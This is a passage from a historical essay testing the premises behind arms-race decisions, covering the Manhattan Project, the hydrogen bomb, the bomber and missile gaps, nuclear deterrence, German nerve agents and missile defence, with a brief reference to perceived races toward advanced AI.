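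These conversations have fuelled a long dispute about whether Heisenberg failed to understand the bomb or chose not to build it. At Farm Hall, his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker claimed that the physicists had not wanted to succeed, which another detainee, Erich Bagge, called absurd. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) describes how the writer Thomas Powers portrayed Heisenberg as a resister who denied Hitler the bomb, while the historian Paul Lawrence Rose judged him morally equivalent to the worst Nazis. Walker, whose view lies between these, thinks the scientists neither conspired to prevent a bomb nor had the means to build one. Popp and colleagues reject his suggestion that the scientists worked as hard as they could. The recordings probably cannot settle the dispute, because the British transcribed only the parts they thought important and little of the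 original German survives.

On any of these accounts, Germany was not building a bomb. The dispute bears more on how close Germany came to trying. Frisch and Peierls had worked out the essentials in a few days, and German physicists were capable of doing the same. If they held back by choice, or because nobody asked them, the Allies could not have safely relied on their holding back in 1940.

### What the Allies could have known

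Some evidence was available much earlier than 1944, and it was easy to collect. For the first few years of the war, Peierls followed what German physicists were publishing. He saw no sign of a crash programme or of any large project occupying many scientists, which he found reassuring. In August 1942, he and Klaus Fuchs, another refugee physicist, surveyed about six months of German papers and again found little to alarm them.

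German journals printed about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many by the people a bomb project would have needed most. Popp and colleagues say Soviet scientists inferred from a German book on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb, and they think the Americans probably never studied the German literature systematically.

Published papers could also be meant to deceive. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, examined a German paper that suggested the Germans did not know something he considered decisive for the American programme. He warned that they might be feigning ignorance. Fuchs had raised a similar possibility about an earlier paper. Popp and colleagues concede that no prudent intelligence officer would have treated such papers as proof.

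The British also had human sources. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) presents the writer Peter Watson's claim that British intelligence knew there was no German bomb project and did not tell the Americans. In the summer of 1942, three German physicists visiting the heavy-water plant at Vemork in Norway secretly told the resistance that Germany was not working on a bomb. The British also received a detailed report from Paul Rosbaud, whom they regarded as reliable.

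If Watson is right, good evidence against the first premise existed just as the Manhattan Project was starting. Sharing it might not have stopped the project, because many American intelligence officers suspected that such reports were disinformation, and a truthful report from 1942 could not rule out a German change of mind in 1943. But it could have justified a much more serious effort to check the premise, at a tiny fraction of the bomb's cost.

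### When the reason disappeared

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the work for the same reason Frisch and Peierls had given. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he explained that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that nobody would use one, because only the threat of retaliation could restrain Hitler. He came to Los Alamos early in 1944 and soon began to doubt that his fear was justified. The bomb demanded so much from the Americans, whose industry was undamaged, that he thought the Germans were unlikely to be ahead. He stayed because he could not rule out a German shortcut.

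In his *Rotblat Account*, Rotblat also recalled a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Late that year, Rotblat learned that Germany had given up on building a bomb long before. He asked to leave the project and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that the Germans would fail.

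Even this one departure may have had other causes. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues the British partly pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with the British over French scientists who wanted to return to Paris, and it suited the head of the British mission to remove members who were not British, such as Rotblat, who was still a Polish citizen.

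Rotblat thought that the others stayed most often out of curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Some colleagues hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He believed that most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. Many may also not have known that the German threat had gone. In a comment on Wellerstein's article, the historian Stan Norris says that Groves was convinced of this by about the beginning of December 1944 and tried to limit the news so that the scientists would keep working. After Germany surrendered in May 1945, the scientists knew that the threat was gone, but the work continued to the first test in July.

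By then the project had other purposes. Two weeks before Germany's surrender, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that the bomb should help win the war more quickly and save American lives, and that the country would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, describes a gradual change from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon to use first against Japan. In July, Szilard and about 70 other scientists petitioned the US government to use the bomb only if Japan had refused to surrender, and reminded it that the original aim had been defence against the Nazis.

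Shortening the war with Japan was not a build-first argument for the bomb, since Japan had no serious atomic programme either. Staying ahead of the Soviet Union was a build-first argument, but it needed its own evidence about Soviet intentions and likely responses. Popp and colleagues say that by 1944 the project had become so large and costly that there could be no question of stopping. That explains why it continued, but the money already spent did not restore the original justification, because the German threat had gone. The people with the authority to stop had found new reasons to go on, and most of those who had joined because of Germany either did not know that the threat had gone or knew and did not act.

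### What the Soviet Union gained

The Allies kept the Manhattan Project secret from Germany. German intelligence apparently had no idea of its scale, and Heisenberg had thought that a wartime bomb was probably beyond Germany's enemies too, according to *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project 1939* (2016). So there is no sign that the project provoked a German race for the bomb. The fourth premise, that building does not hasten or spread the danger, failed because of the Soviet Union, then an ally.

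Fuchs, who had helped Peierls assess the German threat, was a Soviet spy. He went to Los Alamos with the British mission and passed on details of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Security officers at Los Alamos had compiled a thick file on Rotblat, who was supposedly planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets. Rotblat recalled that their chief conceded the file was worthless.

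Haste made the secrets harder to protect. In a 1946 letter that Wellerstein reproduces, Groves admitted that he had cleared some people despite considerable doubts about their loyalty, because the project needed their skills. Others had gained access before anyone had time to investigate them fully. The letter shows that Groves knowingly accepted a greater risk of leaks to finish sooner. It does not prove that haste let in Fuchs, the most important spy, since Wellerstein's guesses about whom Groves meant do not include him.

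Historians disagree about how much time espionage saved. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence from the American project, which implies a saving of two or three years. Belfield gives espionage more credit and says that the Soviets could not otherwise have caught up within four years of the war, but he does not estimate how long they would have needed. According to Houghton, American intelligence had expected no Soviet bomb before 1953. The 1949 test came about four years earlier, but espionage need not account for the whole difference, since the forecasters may also have underrated Soviet science and industry.

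Even without spies, the Soviets learned from Hiroshima, as every government did, that an atomic bomb would work. Until then, anyone considering a programme had to risk an enormous sum on a weapon that might fail, because nobody could test its main principle on a small scale, which the MAUD Committee had called an outstanding difficulty. Walker finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the Manhattan Project and the attacks on Japan. If he is right, the American project hastened the Soviet one by much more than the years saved by espionage.

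### Was it right to build the bomb?

The best defence of the decision starts from the danger that even a brief German monopoly on the bomb might have let Hitler, who was conquering Europe, win the war. The physics was public, German scientists were among the best in the world, and the Allies had no reliable way to confirm that Germany was not building a bomb. If they had waited for proof, it might have been too late to respond. Rotblat, who spent decades campaigning against nuclear weapons, wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

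The case against the Allied bomb project is that Germany was not in the race, that the Allied bomb was not ready before Germany surrendered, and that the project only brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner. Walker argues that without the fear of a German bomb there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Einstein later called his letter to Roosevelt "the greatest mistake" of his life, according to Hypertextbook's *Albert Einstein's letters to President Franklin Delano Roosevelt* (1997). He was probably too hard on himself, since the letter led at first to only $6,000 of research, and the MAUD report did more to bring about a full programme.

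The decision to build the bomb was a series of decisions, some better supported by the evidence than others. Paying for research in 1939 and 1940 was cheap and clearly reasonable. The industrial commitment of 1941 and 1942 was defensible given the stakes, but it should have been accompanied by a much greater effort to find out what Germany was doing. By December 1944, the German threat could no longer justify finishing the bomb.

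We can only guess how much sooner nuclear weapons arrived because of the fear of a German bomb. Belfield, who compares this race with the later American fear of Soviet missiles, suggests perhaps a decade. He reasons that the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American output in its peak year, which would have been hard to justify in peacetime. He speculates that if the bomb had first appeared after Stalin's death in March 1953, governments might have had a better chance of agreeing to control it. The historian Richard Rhodes, in a 2013 interview for the Nuclear Museum, considered the bomb inevitable because of the nature of scientific research. Both could be right, but the bomb would have had to arrive almost eight years later to come after Stalin's death. If the fear of Germany brought it forward by only four or five years, then without that fear it would still have arrived while Stalin was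 in power.

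## Did the hydrogen bomb and the missile build-up answer real Soviet leads?

The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 showed that the Soviet Union could build nuclear weapons, and Americans argued about how to respond. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), the physicist Herbert York, a former director of a weapons laboratory, describes most of the proposals as extensions of existing work, such as finding more uranium and making more atomic bombs. The exception was a crash programme for a hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse, and its power has no natural limit because designers can keep adding cheap fuel. Scientists expected it to be perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

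### The advice and the decision

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, consulted its scientific advisers, a committee led by Robert Oppenheimer. On 30 October 1949, the committee reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but all eight members present opposed making that effort (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

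Six of the committee's members wanted the United States to renounce the hydrogen bomb unconditionally. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would have one within a decade, and they did not expect American work to deter Soviet work. They also thought that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite all nations to join a pledge to renounce it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke it, even without inspectors. The committee did not oppose all nuclear weapons, and it also recommended studies of how to produce more nuclear material and harder work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. Its members doubted the third premise, that possession protects, and they offered the president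 a safer means, which he had to consider under the sixth premise.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb, such as Edward Teller, replied that the Soviets would build one sooner or later. According to York, they thought that not building the bomb would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender.

The commissioners told President Truman that they could not finally resolve the question themselves, as their report in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* shows. On 31 January 1950, Truman directed them to continue developing the Super. Klaus Fuchs had confessed in writing to spying for the Soviet Union four days earlier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) leaves open how much the confession affected this first decision, but holds that the Fuchs case definitely influenced a second directive, six weeks later, for an all-out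 programme. Several of the scientists who had opposed the bomb then worked on it. Daniel Ellsberg believed that the only person to leave the programme over it was his own father, a factory designer, who kept his reason secret, as Haydn Belfield recounts in *Are you really in a race?*

### A real race

Unlike the German bomb, the Soviet hydrogen bomb was a serious project, and it began before Truman's decision. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (Goncharov, 1996) describes a small group of theorists at work by June 1946 and a government order in June 1948 to investigate a hydrogen bomb. The order followed intelligence about American research, including papers from Fuchs, which Soviet leaders took as evidence that the United States might be close to major advances. The American work actually had low priority and had produced nothing practical. Soviet officials had also been hard to reassure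 in 1945, when they stayed worried even after Niels Bohr told a physicist they had sent to question him that a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal".

Truman's announcement turned two research efforts into a race. According to Goncharov's *The Race Accelerates* (1996), a Soviet committee met within four days to discuss how to speed up the work, and on 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered a one-megaton bomb, equal in energy to a million tons of TNT, for 1954.

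| Date | Country | Test | Yield in megatons | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike | 10 | Two-stage experiment with liquid fuel |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake | 0.4 | Single-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo | 15 | Two-stage, solid fuel, readily adaptable for aircraft |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37 | 1.6 | Two-stage bomb, dropped from an aircraft |

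In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel, so a small first explosion can set off a second one of almost any size. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam worked out the idea in 1951. The Layer Cake instead packed a limited amount of fusion fuel around an atomic bomb. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) puts its power at 20 times that of the Nagasaki bomb, but the United States had already tested a more powerful ordinary atomic bomb, of 0.5 megatons, in November 1952. *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) points out that the gap between American and Soviet tests of comparable designs was three years. The American lead looks like less than ten months only if the Layer Cake, tested in August 1953, is counted as the first Soviet hydrogen bomb.

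### Could the United States have waited?

Andrei Sakharov, who conceived the Layer Cake and later became the Soviet Union's best-known dissident, dismissed the idea that Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have worked. He thought Stalin's government would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. In his memoirs, quoted in AIP's *Sakharov on His Intellectual Evolution*, he called his own outlook at the time "practically a mirror image" of Teller's. Soviet leaders, unlike American ones, had needed no persuading to build the bomb.

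York accepts that the Soviets might have gone ahead regardless, but argues that the United States could still have waited safely. He considers what would have happened if Truman had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had tested the Layer Cake in August 1953, as it did. American instruments would have detected the test and shown that it was partly a fusion explosion. The United States would already have had its 0.5-megaton atomic bomb, so it would not have been behind. It would then have started a crash programme, with better computers and more experimental data than in 1950. York calculates that it would have tested something like Mike between September 1955 and April 1956.

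In York's worst plausible case, the Soviet Union still tests its two-stage bomb in November 1955, and the United States is at most about five months behind. York thinks this delay would not have mattered, because a country typically needs several years after its first test to build a large number of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. In the case he considers most probable, the Soviet test comes only in 1957 or 1958, because Soviet scientists have no American explosion to show them that a better design exists.

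Goncharov's account, published two decades later, supports York on this last point. In November 1953 the Soviet government ordered work on a larger single-stage bomb, which turned out to be a dead end. Reports of the Bravo test convinced the designers that the Americans had found something better, and within about two months they had worked out how to use radiation to compress the second stage. The fourth premise therefore fails, because the American programme brought the Soviet superbomb closer. It's hard to say how much closer, since Soviet scientists had been looking for a two-stage design since before the Mike test and might have found one unaided.

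York's reconstruction depends on facts that nobody knew in January 1950, such as how fast the Soviet work would go. But the main reason for thinking that waiting was safe, the large American stock of atomic bombs, was already in the advisers' report, which the president had. Delay still might not have achieved much. York hoped that it could have lasted until Eisenhower and Khrushchev were in power, since both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, but he put the chance of their keeping the superbomb out of the world at much less than even. He favored waiting because he thought so large a benefit was worth a small risk.

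### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The United States pursued the hydrogen bomb in the correct belief that the Soviet Union was working on one too. The next two American scares were over the number of Soviet weapons, which the United States estimated wrongly.

From 1954 to 1957, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had, or would have, hundreds of long-range bombers. Belfield reports that the United States built its own fleet up to more than 2,500 bombers over the same years, while the Soviet Union had only 30 of its M-4 jet bombers in 1956 and eventually produced 93, none of which could reach the continental United States as intended. This comparison somewhat understates the Soviet force because it leaves out the propeller-driven Tu-95, another heavy bomber. In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), American agencies put the whole heavy force at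 about 150 bombers and tankers. That force was a real threat to American cities, but it was much smaller than the American one.

The missile gap began with a real Soviet lead. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. The United States did not have a fully successful ICBM test until November 1958. In the Gaither Report of November 1957, a panel of experts warned President Eisenhower that the Soviets would soon be far ahead in missiles. A large enough Soviet missile force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate. According to Ellsberg, the Air Force and the CIA were almost certain that the Soviets would have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and expected them to have thousands later in the decade.

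There was little evidence of a Soviet missile lead. In April 1960, a group of intelligence analysts reported that the only operational ICBM site they could identify was the test range at Tyuratam. The official estimate at the time projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. By June 1961, the intelligence agencies still could not confirm the location of any launch site outside the test range, and they disagreed widely about how many launchers they had missed.

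| Estimate of June 1961 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 | Mid-1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 | 200–400 |
| Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 | 850 |
| State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 | none given |
| Army and Navy | a few | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |

The agencies described their main figure for 1961 as a general approximation, based on their sense of the programme's pace and a judgement about how much they had probably failed to detect. The head of Air Force intelligence reached a higher figure by reasoning from Soviet aims. He thought that Soviet leaders wanted to eliminate the United States as a rival and needed clear military superiority to do it. He attributed the lack of visible missiles to Soviet secrecy and to the large areas that American intelligence had not covered, so hardly any evidence could have reassured him, as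 was also true of the MAUD Committee in 1941.

But in an annex to the estimate, the CIA and its partner agencies observed that the Soviets were testing missiles at a deliberate pace, not on a crash basis. The missile was also awkward to deploy in large numbers because it was huge, depended on railways, and used fuel that crews could not store in it.

Better information arrived that summer. Corona satellites photographed a number of Soviet sites, and Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, supplied material on the missile programme's difficulties. According to Weapons and Warfare, this material did not immediately change the estimates, because it differed so much from what analysts expected and because they were not yet sure they could trust him.

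Belfield, following Ellsberg's memoir, dates the correction to an estimate of 7 June 1961 and puts the Soviet force at exactly four ICBMs. The date must be wrong, since the 7 June estimate gave 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies lowered the figure to between 10 and 25 launchers in a revised estimate, number 11-8/1-61, which *Proyecto Corona*, a collection of declassified documents, dates to 21 September. Ellsberg placed his four missiles at Plesetsk in northern Russia, so he was probably recalling the number at that one site rather than the official total. The date matters because officials still had an estimate several times too high through most of that summer's crisis over Berlin. But on either count the United States was ahead, with about 40 ICBMs and a far larger bomber force.

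In Ellsberg's view, the small number of Soviet missiles also virtually demolished the belief that the Soviet Union was pursuing world conquest as Hitler had. Khrushchev had boasted of turning out missiles "like sausages", but he was bluffing. The CIA's annex had calculated that one large factory could have produced 200 to 300 missiles by mid-1961, and American analysts had assumed that the Soviet Union wanted to build as many as it could. It had evidently chosen not to try, though these were the only years in which it might have gained the ability to disarm the United States.

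### Why the build-up continued

The correction did not stop the American programme. From about 40 ICBMs in 1961, the force grew to more than 1,000 by 1967.

The revised count covered the missiles the Soviet Union already had, but American officials were planning for the number it might have several years later. Even the Army and Navy, which saw only a few launchers in 1961, thought it prudent to expect between 150 and 300 by 1964. Robert McNamara, secretary of defence for most of the decade, said in a 1967 speech that the Soviet Union had very few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, so the United States insured itself against that possibility. He added that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large a force.

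Belfield puts more weight on secrecy. The Army's and Navy's doubts had little influence in the 1950s, and officials classified the corrected estimate above top secret, which helped the myth persist. Secrecy can't explain much of what happened after 21 October 1961, when the deputy secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a public speech that the United States was well ahead. Belfield mentions a more lasting cause in reply to a reader. Stopping a crash programme is probably harder than declining to start one, because once it is under way, armed services and manufacturers have a stake in it. The seventh premise had failed in the same way at Los Alamos.

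Publishing the truth may also have done harm. Khrushchev had just withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany when Gilpatric spoke. Belfield, again drawing on Ellsberg, suggests that the Soviets took the speech as a deliberate humiliation, which may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. He also treats the largest nuclear test in history, on 30 October, as an immediate response to the speech. That seems unlikely, because the Soviets could hardly have prepared a bomb of more than 50 megatons in the nine days between the two.

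Belfield thinks it plausible that the false alarm over a missile gap brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by around five years. But by his own chronology, the United States had already attempted an ICBM test in June 1957, before the Soviet success and the Gaither Report, so fear of a gap cannot have started American development. It more likely affected how many missiles the country bought and how quickly.

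### Which mistake is commoner?

In a 2022 essay, Belfield warns people who may one day feel they have to win a race to advanced AI. He relies mainly on the Manhattan Project and the missile gap, in which able and well-meaning people wrongly believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy. He also cites the bomber gap and the Soviet germ weapons programme, which he thinks grew partly out of a mistaken belief that the Americans were cheating on a treaty.

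In the comments, a reader, Stefan, objected that both main cases support the same conclusion, while counterexamples are mentioned only briefly and do not affect the lessons. He suggested collecting all the relevant historical examples to see whether people generally overestimate their enemies. Another reader thought that Belfield was judging with hindsight, and that the decision-makers were right to give weight to the worst outcome under great uncertainty.

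Belfield conceded most of this. He wrote that the essay would be "quite clearly" inadequate as an argument for an overall pattern, because he had not defined the full set of cases and critics could fairly say he had picked them by their outcome. He meant it as a cautionary tale that would prompt people to check whether a race exists. He did offer some theoretical reasons to expect exaggeration, such as paranoia, risk aversion, and the interest of armed forces and their suppliers in larger budgets. He said he would like someone to investigate which error is more common.

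Americans also underestimated the Soviets, as when official forecasts put the first Soviet atomic bomb years too late. York notes that most American atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, and the two countries' first tests were four years and six weeks apart. Many officials had forgotten the scientists' forecast or never heard it, and they thought of the Soviet Union as technologically backward. The Oppenheimer committee was also too optimistic when it doubted that the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade. They had a two-stage bomb in six years, with some help from American tests.

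The best-known evidence that the United States underestimated Soviet forces comes from Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had warned while at RAND in the 1950s that American bombers were vulnerable to surprise attack. In 1974 he compared American defence secretaries' forecasts of Soviet forces from the 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The forecasts of missile numbers had mostly been too low, often even at the upper end of their ranges. Wohlstetter used this to attack the popular idea that exaggerated American fears drove the arms race.

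Declassified estimates from those years fit his finding. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963) found no sign that the Soviet Union was trying to outstrip or even match the United States in the number of weapons that could reach the other's territory. In 1972, the first agreement to limit these forces froze the Soviet Union at about 1,600 ICBM launchers and the United States at 1,054.

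Wohlstetter's evidence covers forecasts made after the missile gap, so it is compatible with Belfield's. Together they suggest that analysts first overestimated the Soviet missile force and later underestimated its growth. In the 1950s, analysts saw few missiles and assumed that many more were hidden. Analysts in the mid-1960s expected the slow build-up they saw to stay slow, and embarrassment over the missile gap may have made them more cautious. The Soviet Union may also have built so many missiles partly because the United States had, in which case the early overestimate helped make the later forecasts too low.

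The June 1961 forecasts can be compared with a later estimate, published by the State Department, in which analysts expected 205 to 235 Soviet launchers in mid-1964. The Air Force had forecast 850, about four times as many. The main forecast of 200 to 400 was right only at its lower end, while the Army and Navy's range of 150 to 300 was centred almost exactly on the later figure. The Army and Navy had also been closest for 1961. Each service's forecast suited its interests, since the Air Force would operate the American ICBMs and the other two competed with it for money. By the early 1970s, though, the Soviet force had passed even the 1,450 launchers that the Air Force had predicted for 1966, so the Air Force had been badly wrong about the timing but right to expect a large force.

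People start crash programmes in response to alarms, so the question for a build-first argument is how often alarms are right. A count of all forecasts would not quite answer it. Suppose that 20 rivals out of 100 are really racing, and that intelligence agencies judge each of the 100 correctly four times in five. They will raise 16 true alarms and 16 false ones, and miss four races. Half of the crash programmes that follow will be mistakes, even though the agencies are no more likely to misjudge a peaceful rival than a racing one. If 50 of the 100 were racing, the same agencies would raise 40 true alarms and 10 false ones, and miss 10 races. How sceptical to be of an alarm therefore depends heavily on how often rivals really race, which neither Belfield's cases nor Wohlstetter's forecasts can show.

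## Did deterrence and missile defence give the protection promised?

The third premise, that possessing a weapon protects its owner, must be tested separately, because even a weapon built in response to a false alarm might protect its owner afterwards. The American and Soviet nuclear arsenals could protect their owners only by deterrence. Both countries also tried to build defences to stop missiles in flight, and those efforts affected how safe deterrence was.

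### How deterrence works

Nuclear weapons deter a nuclear attack only if the attacker expects the victim to still be able to retaliate, believes it would, and thinks the damage would outweigh any gain. To retaliate, the victim needs some of its warheads to survive, along with leaders or deputies who have the authority to act. Their order must reach the crews, and the remaining weapons must get past any defences. Strategists call the ability to do all this a second-strike capability.

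Fifty warheads on hidden submarines may deter an attack better than 500 at a few airfields, because they are more likely to survive a first strike. The supposed missile gap caused such alarm because American bombers were exposed on the ground. When both sides can retaliate, neither gains by striking first or has to hurry in a crisis. If their forces are vulnerable, each side has a reason to fire before it loses them.

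Reliable nuclear deterrence may make conventional war more likely. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) presents a model in which the temptation to strike first depends on the other side's ability to retaliate. In the model, a real danger of a nuclear first strike makes conventional war much less likely. By the same reasoning, two states that are confident neither will use nuclear weapons have less to fear from a conventional war.

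### The record since 1945

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never openly fought each other. To find out whether nuclear weapons explain this, researchers have compared how often different pairs of states fight. One early result suggested that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to go to war than other pairs. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, traced this figure to a computational error. With better methods, they found that such pairs were not significantly less likely to fight wars. However, the data could easily miss a real effect, because few pairs of states both have the bomb and war between any two states is rare.

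Bell and Miller also found more low-level conflict when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, apparently because states expand their interests once they have the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed the evidence and argued that Bell and Miller had made questionable assumptions about how comparable different pairs of states are. Suh found the emboldening effect less robust with other methods, but did find that other states were less likely to target a nuclear-armed state in military disputes.

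This is some support for the third premise, though some of the violence may have shifted to indirect conflicts. Atwell and Logan (2026) added these conflicts to the data in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were significantly more likely to engage in them. Nuclear weapons may not be the cause, since bitter rivals are the states most likely both to want them and to back opposite sides in other countries' wars.

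### How much does survival prove?

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain was out of contact with Moscow and thought war had begun. According to crew members' later recollections, he wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, another senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm.

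Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, believed that the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which quotes him, gives figures that work out to more than one nuclear close call per decade on average. No war followed these close calls, but that could be because the safeguards worked or because the world was lucky.

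The absence of nuclear war since 1945 does little to settle whether deterrence worked. If the chance of nuclear war is p every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years is (1 − p)^81.

| Yearly risk of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 3% | 8% | 95% |

The absence of nuclear war so far is good evidence against an annual risk of 3% or more. It is poor evidence for choosing between 0.1% and 1%, because someone who initially thought the two equally likely should now consider 0.1% only about twice as likely as 1%. Yet a 1% annual risk makes nuclear war in the coming century more likely than not, while a 0.1% risk makes it unlikely. The evidence is weaker still for a war that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to look back on it.

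Nuclear deterrence therefore leaves the world with a state risk of unknown size. Nobody can observe how the same 81 years would have gone without nuclear weapons, either. The superpowers might have fought a third world war, or they might have been too exhausted by the second to try.

### German nerve agents

Deterrence depends on what an attacker believes, so a weapon that does not exist can sometimes deter, as may have happened in the Second World War. In December 1936, Gerhard Schrader, a chemist at the German company IG Farben, discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, while looking for insecticides. Two years later he made sarin, which was about ten times as toxic. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* reports that Germany went on to produce more than 12,000 tons of tabun. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany had any.

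The story of how Hitler decided against using nerve agents comes largely from Otto Ambros, an IG Farben chemist who testified in his own defence after the war. His account, in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*, describes a meeting on 15 May 1943 at which Hitler asked what the other side was doing. Hitler accepted that countries with petroleum could make more mustard gas, but he believed Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros replied that tabun was probably known abroad, because it had been publicised in 1902 and sarin had appeared in patents. In the continuation of his testimony, which PHDN reproduces, Ambros said he also warned that if Germany used the gases, other countries could soon copy them and make much larger quantities.

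Ambros may have made an honest mistake. Von Hippel (2022) suggests that Ambros noticed American journals had stopped publishing certain chemical research and inferred that the missing work concerned nerve agents, when the censors were hiding research on the insecticide DDT. According to HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*, the chemist Frank Dinan thinks Ambros deliberately misled Hitler. Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of tabun, and Ambros must have known that IG Farben's patent was secret.

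The evidence that this exchange decided anything is fairly weak. Ambros was on trial for war crimes and had an obvious interest in appearing to have prevented gas warfare. Speer's memoirs also describe the meeting, and Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VIII* records the judges' view that Ambros "may be credited" with helping to dissuade Hitler. But in June 1946, according to the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT*, Speer testified that no military leader favoured gas, because the Allies controlled the air and unprotected German cities would have suffered a catastrophe. He didn't mention Allied nerve agents.

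The Allies had enough ordinary gas for that fear to be reasonable. In May 1942, Churchill publicly threatened to use gas against Germany on the largest possible scale if Germany used it against the Soviet Union. In *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, Legro (2000) adds that many of the newest agents were not ready when the war began, that Germany's early victories made gas seem unnecessary, and that raw materials later ran short. The false belief about Allied nerve agents was probably one of several reasons Germany did not use gas, and it may have mattered mainly to Hitler.

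Tabun itself could not deter the Allies, because they did not know it existed. In July 1944, Churchill considered using gas if Germany attacked London with V-2 rockets, but his military chiefs talked him out of it for reasons unrelated to tabun. Keeping a deterrent ready was also dangerous. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari set fire to an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas injured at least 617 servicemen and merchant sailors, 83 of whom died. It also injured an unknown number of civilians. Secrecy added to the deaths, because medical staff did not at first know they were treating mustard gas injuries.

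### How a shield can make matters worse

A defence that stopped every missile would be better protection than a threat of revenge, but a partial defence can be worse than none, because it protects a country far better if that country strikes first than if it waits to be attacked. Suppose two enemies have 1,000 warheads each, and one acquires enough interceptors to stop 100. If the other side attacks first with all 1,000, 900 get through. But if the country with interceptors strikes first and destroys 900 enemy warheads, it can stop the remaining 100.

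The other side can see this too, so it has to fear a first strike whatever the shield's owner intends. It may build more missiles to restore its ability to retaliate, or prepare to launch at the first warning, which makes a false alarm like the one in 1983 more dangerous. American intelligence analysts applied this reasoning to Soviet defences in 1983. They thought the Soviets would have little confidence in stopping a full American attack but would value their defences against a weakened retaliation. Podvig quotes their estimate in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* and observes that Soviet leaders drew the same conclusion about American defences.

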